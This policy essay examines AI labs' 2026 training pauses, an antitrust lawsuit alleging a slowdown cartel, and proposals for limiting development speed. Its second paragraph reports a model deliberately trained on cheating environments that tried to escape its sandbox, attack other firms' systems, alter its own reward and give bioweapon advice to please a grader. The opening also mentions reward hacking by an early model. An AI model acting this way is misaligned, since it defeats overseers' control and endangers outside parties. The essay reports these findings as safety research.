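In February, Anthropic researchers noticed that an early version of Mythos was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, undid three days of training and changed the tasks. But by spring, the company was producing training environments (the sets of tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. In that time it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse accidents in the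 summer. That is hard to prove, but the pause did give the checkers time to catch up.

A later experiment shows how much researchers can learn from material they already have. Anthropic collected 80 real training environments in which a model had cheated or could have cheated, and deliberately trained an Opus-class model on them. The researchers then put the model in simulated situations, some based on the summer's incidents, with another AI system simulating the computers around it. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. It also altered its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly.

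So researchers need time with the newest model they have, but they don't necessarily need the next one. *Against racing to AGI* made a similar point about having more time at each level of capability. None of the pauses lasted long enough to show when this would stop being true. Researchers probably still have plenty to learn from existing models after six weeks, but they might not after five years, especially if the dangers people fear most appear only in more capable systems.

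### How much did the race weaken?

The pauses are weak evidence about the end of a race, because it isn't clear that the race slowed much. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of uncertainty from about 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the company's test scores rose as much in the last year as in the previous two. METR thinks AI's help with the research is probably the main reason for the speedup, which may apply only to well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. A pause of a few weeks would also barely show in a yearly comparison.

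Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in early November. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and its smaller Sol model, and Google had released Gemini Neon. Customers could therefore compare companies throughout, and the companies still had reason to worry about falling behind.

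The three earlier pauses followed accidents, which makes it harder to say what the slower pace contributed. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers will put people on security whether or not it trains fewer models. The effect of the November delay is easier to isolate, because Amodei said no security incident had caused it.

Anthropic's delay is also harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. But in October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something. A listed company would still face that risk if it had lost all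 its rivals.

The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI dealt with the same pressure by staying private. In September Altman postponed its share sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better without public shareholders. The two decisions suggest that both companies expect investors to dislike delay, at least while there are rivals to fall behind. (Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the press reported its delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise says little about what investors thought.)

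The pauses show that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks and survive. OpenAI did it twice within about two months, although the employees' letter had described intense pressure against doing so and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained why no company could risk it. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI had a frightening accident to explain. Stopping for a year would be much more expensive.

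### Is a slowdown a cartel?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the chief rivals in AI have agreed that progress should be slower than competition would make it, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The alleged agreement consists mostly of the essay and the three public replies to it, but the plaintiffs also cite the July letter.

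The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide to slow down on its own. The Indian Express compares this to four carmakers each choosing to add a safety feature before designing their next car. The plaintiffs allege something more like a promise that none of the four will build a faster car. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The case therefore threatens only a voluntary agreement between companies. Even if the plaintiffs won, a company could still pause alone and Congress could still pass a common rule.

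In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, and the court has not yet decided the main question of whether there was an illegal agreement.

The legality of such an agreement depends heavily on how a court classifies it. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, judges weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without weighing anything, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save a pacing agreement if a court classifies it as one of these. A judge would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable,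 which is legally safer but does less to slow development.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own trouble by talking about slowing down at all. He thinks they could have presented the plan as joint work on safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect, Clubic reports. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, goes further and calls the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. The French AI company Mistral has also accused established firms of seeking rules that favour them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

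These critics are right that a slowdown could protect the leading companies. But they are questioning the companies' motives, and a company can want both more safety and less competition. On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Each has since stopped or delayed some training on its own. That doesn't prove their motives were pure, but a company that only wanted a cartel would have had little reason to slow down before its rivals committed to doing the same.

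Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly second in command of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns about a different kind of pact, in which AI companies agree not to deploy safety measures. They could be accused of agreeing not to improve their products. The German carmakers' deal on AdBlue tanks was illegal in Europe for much the same reason. AI companies could be tempted to make such a pact. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. If every company's monitoring took that much, they could all save money by agreeing on a cheaper system, without worrying that a rival would embarrass them with a better one.

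David Lawrence, formerly the antitrust division's policy director, argues that agreements to cooperate on preventing catastrophe increase output and help competition. He says the law already protects them through the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project, provided the restriction isn't the project's main purpose.

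In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that price competition would lead to unsafe work. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Lawrence avoids this problem by applying the idea of a shared hazard to competition itself. He argues that preventing a disaster would protect competition, because a disaster would leave fewer products and perhaps fewer companies. His argument works best for a narrow limit on the most dangerous systems. It would be harder to use for a general slowdown that also delayed improvements such as better travel advice.

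Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another thought the major developers had already shown that their own incentives were not enough, and wanted regulation in advance. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to begin.

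Legal uncertainty may already have limited joint safety testing. Lawfare suggests that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they may have kept to released ones because sharing unreleased ones could attract regulators' attention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues more broadly that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter companies from useful joint testing and sharing. Even an investigation that found nothing wrong could last for years and require millions of pages of documents.

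### Limiting speed without ending rivalry

Several proposals would limit how fast companies develop AI but let them go on competing over everything else, including safety. In his second essay Amodei sets out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government, or testers it approves, would examine models and could block dangerous ones.
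- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and officials could stop training if a company failed to meet them.

The first of these would partly fill the gap in California's law for models a company keeps to itself. Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could go further and people could still sue a careless company that had obeyed every rule. This would give companies reasons to do more than the law required.

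The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Suppose a company finishes a new leading model every three months. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 15% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep it out until its successor was nearly ready, so each model would in effect be built with help from the one before last. During the wait, the company could still study the new model and use it for safety and security research, once it judged the model safe to use internally.

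It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model not to cheat, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions.

Companies would still compete for staff under rules like these. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some recruits may praise a practice only to seem like a good fit. Amodei's account also supports his own strategy, so he isn't a neutral source. Still, it describes how recruiting can spread safety practices among rivals,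 which would continue at a slower pace but end if only one company remained.

A limit on speed can also change which safety findings companies share. Suppose two companies must each prove that they can monitor a more capable model before training it, and each expects to need six months. One finds a method that would save three months. If each company may proceed as soon as it passes, the company that found the method gains a three-month lead by keeping it secret. If neither may proceed until both pass, that company gains by sharing the method, but it has less reason to look for one in the first place, because its rival could do the work instead. A government could reward both research and sharing by letting a company proceed first only if it had published its method.

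Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a shared limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its own scores to start discussion of an agreement, even though rivals could use the information. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models (Under30CEO, *AI Development Speed Limits*).

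Pachocki hasn't named a first limit, and he admits that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies held to the same score would therefore work harder on those techniques, so some of the competition would continue. They would also have to believe one another's figures, which probably means letting outsiders check them.
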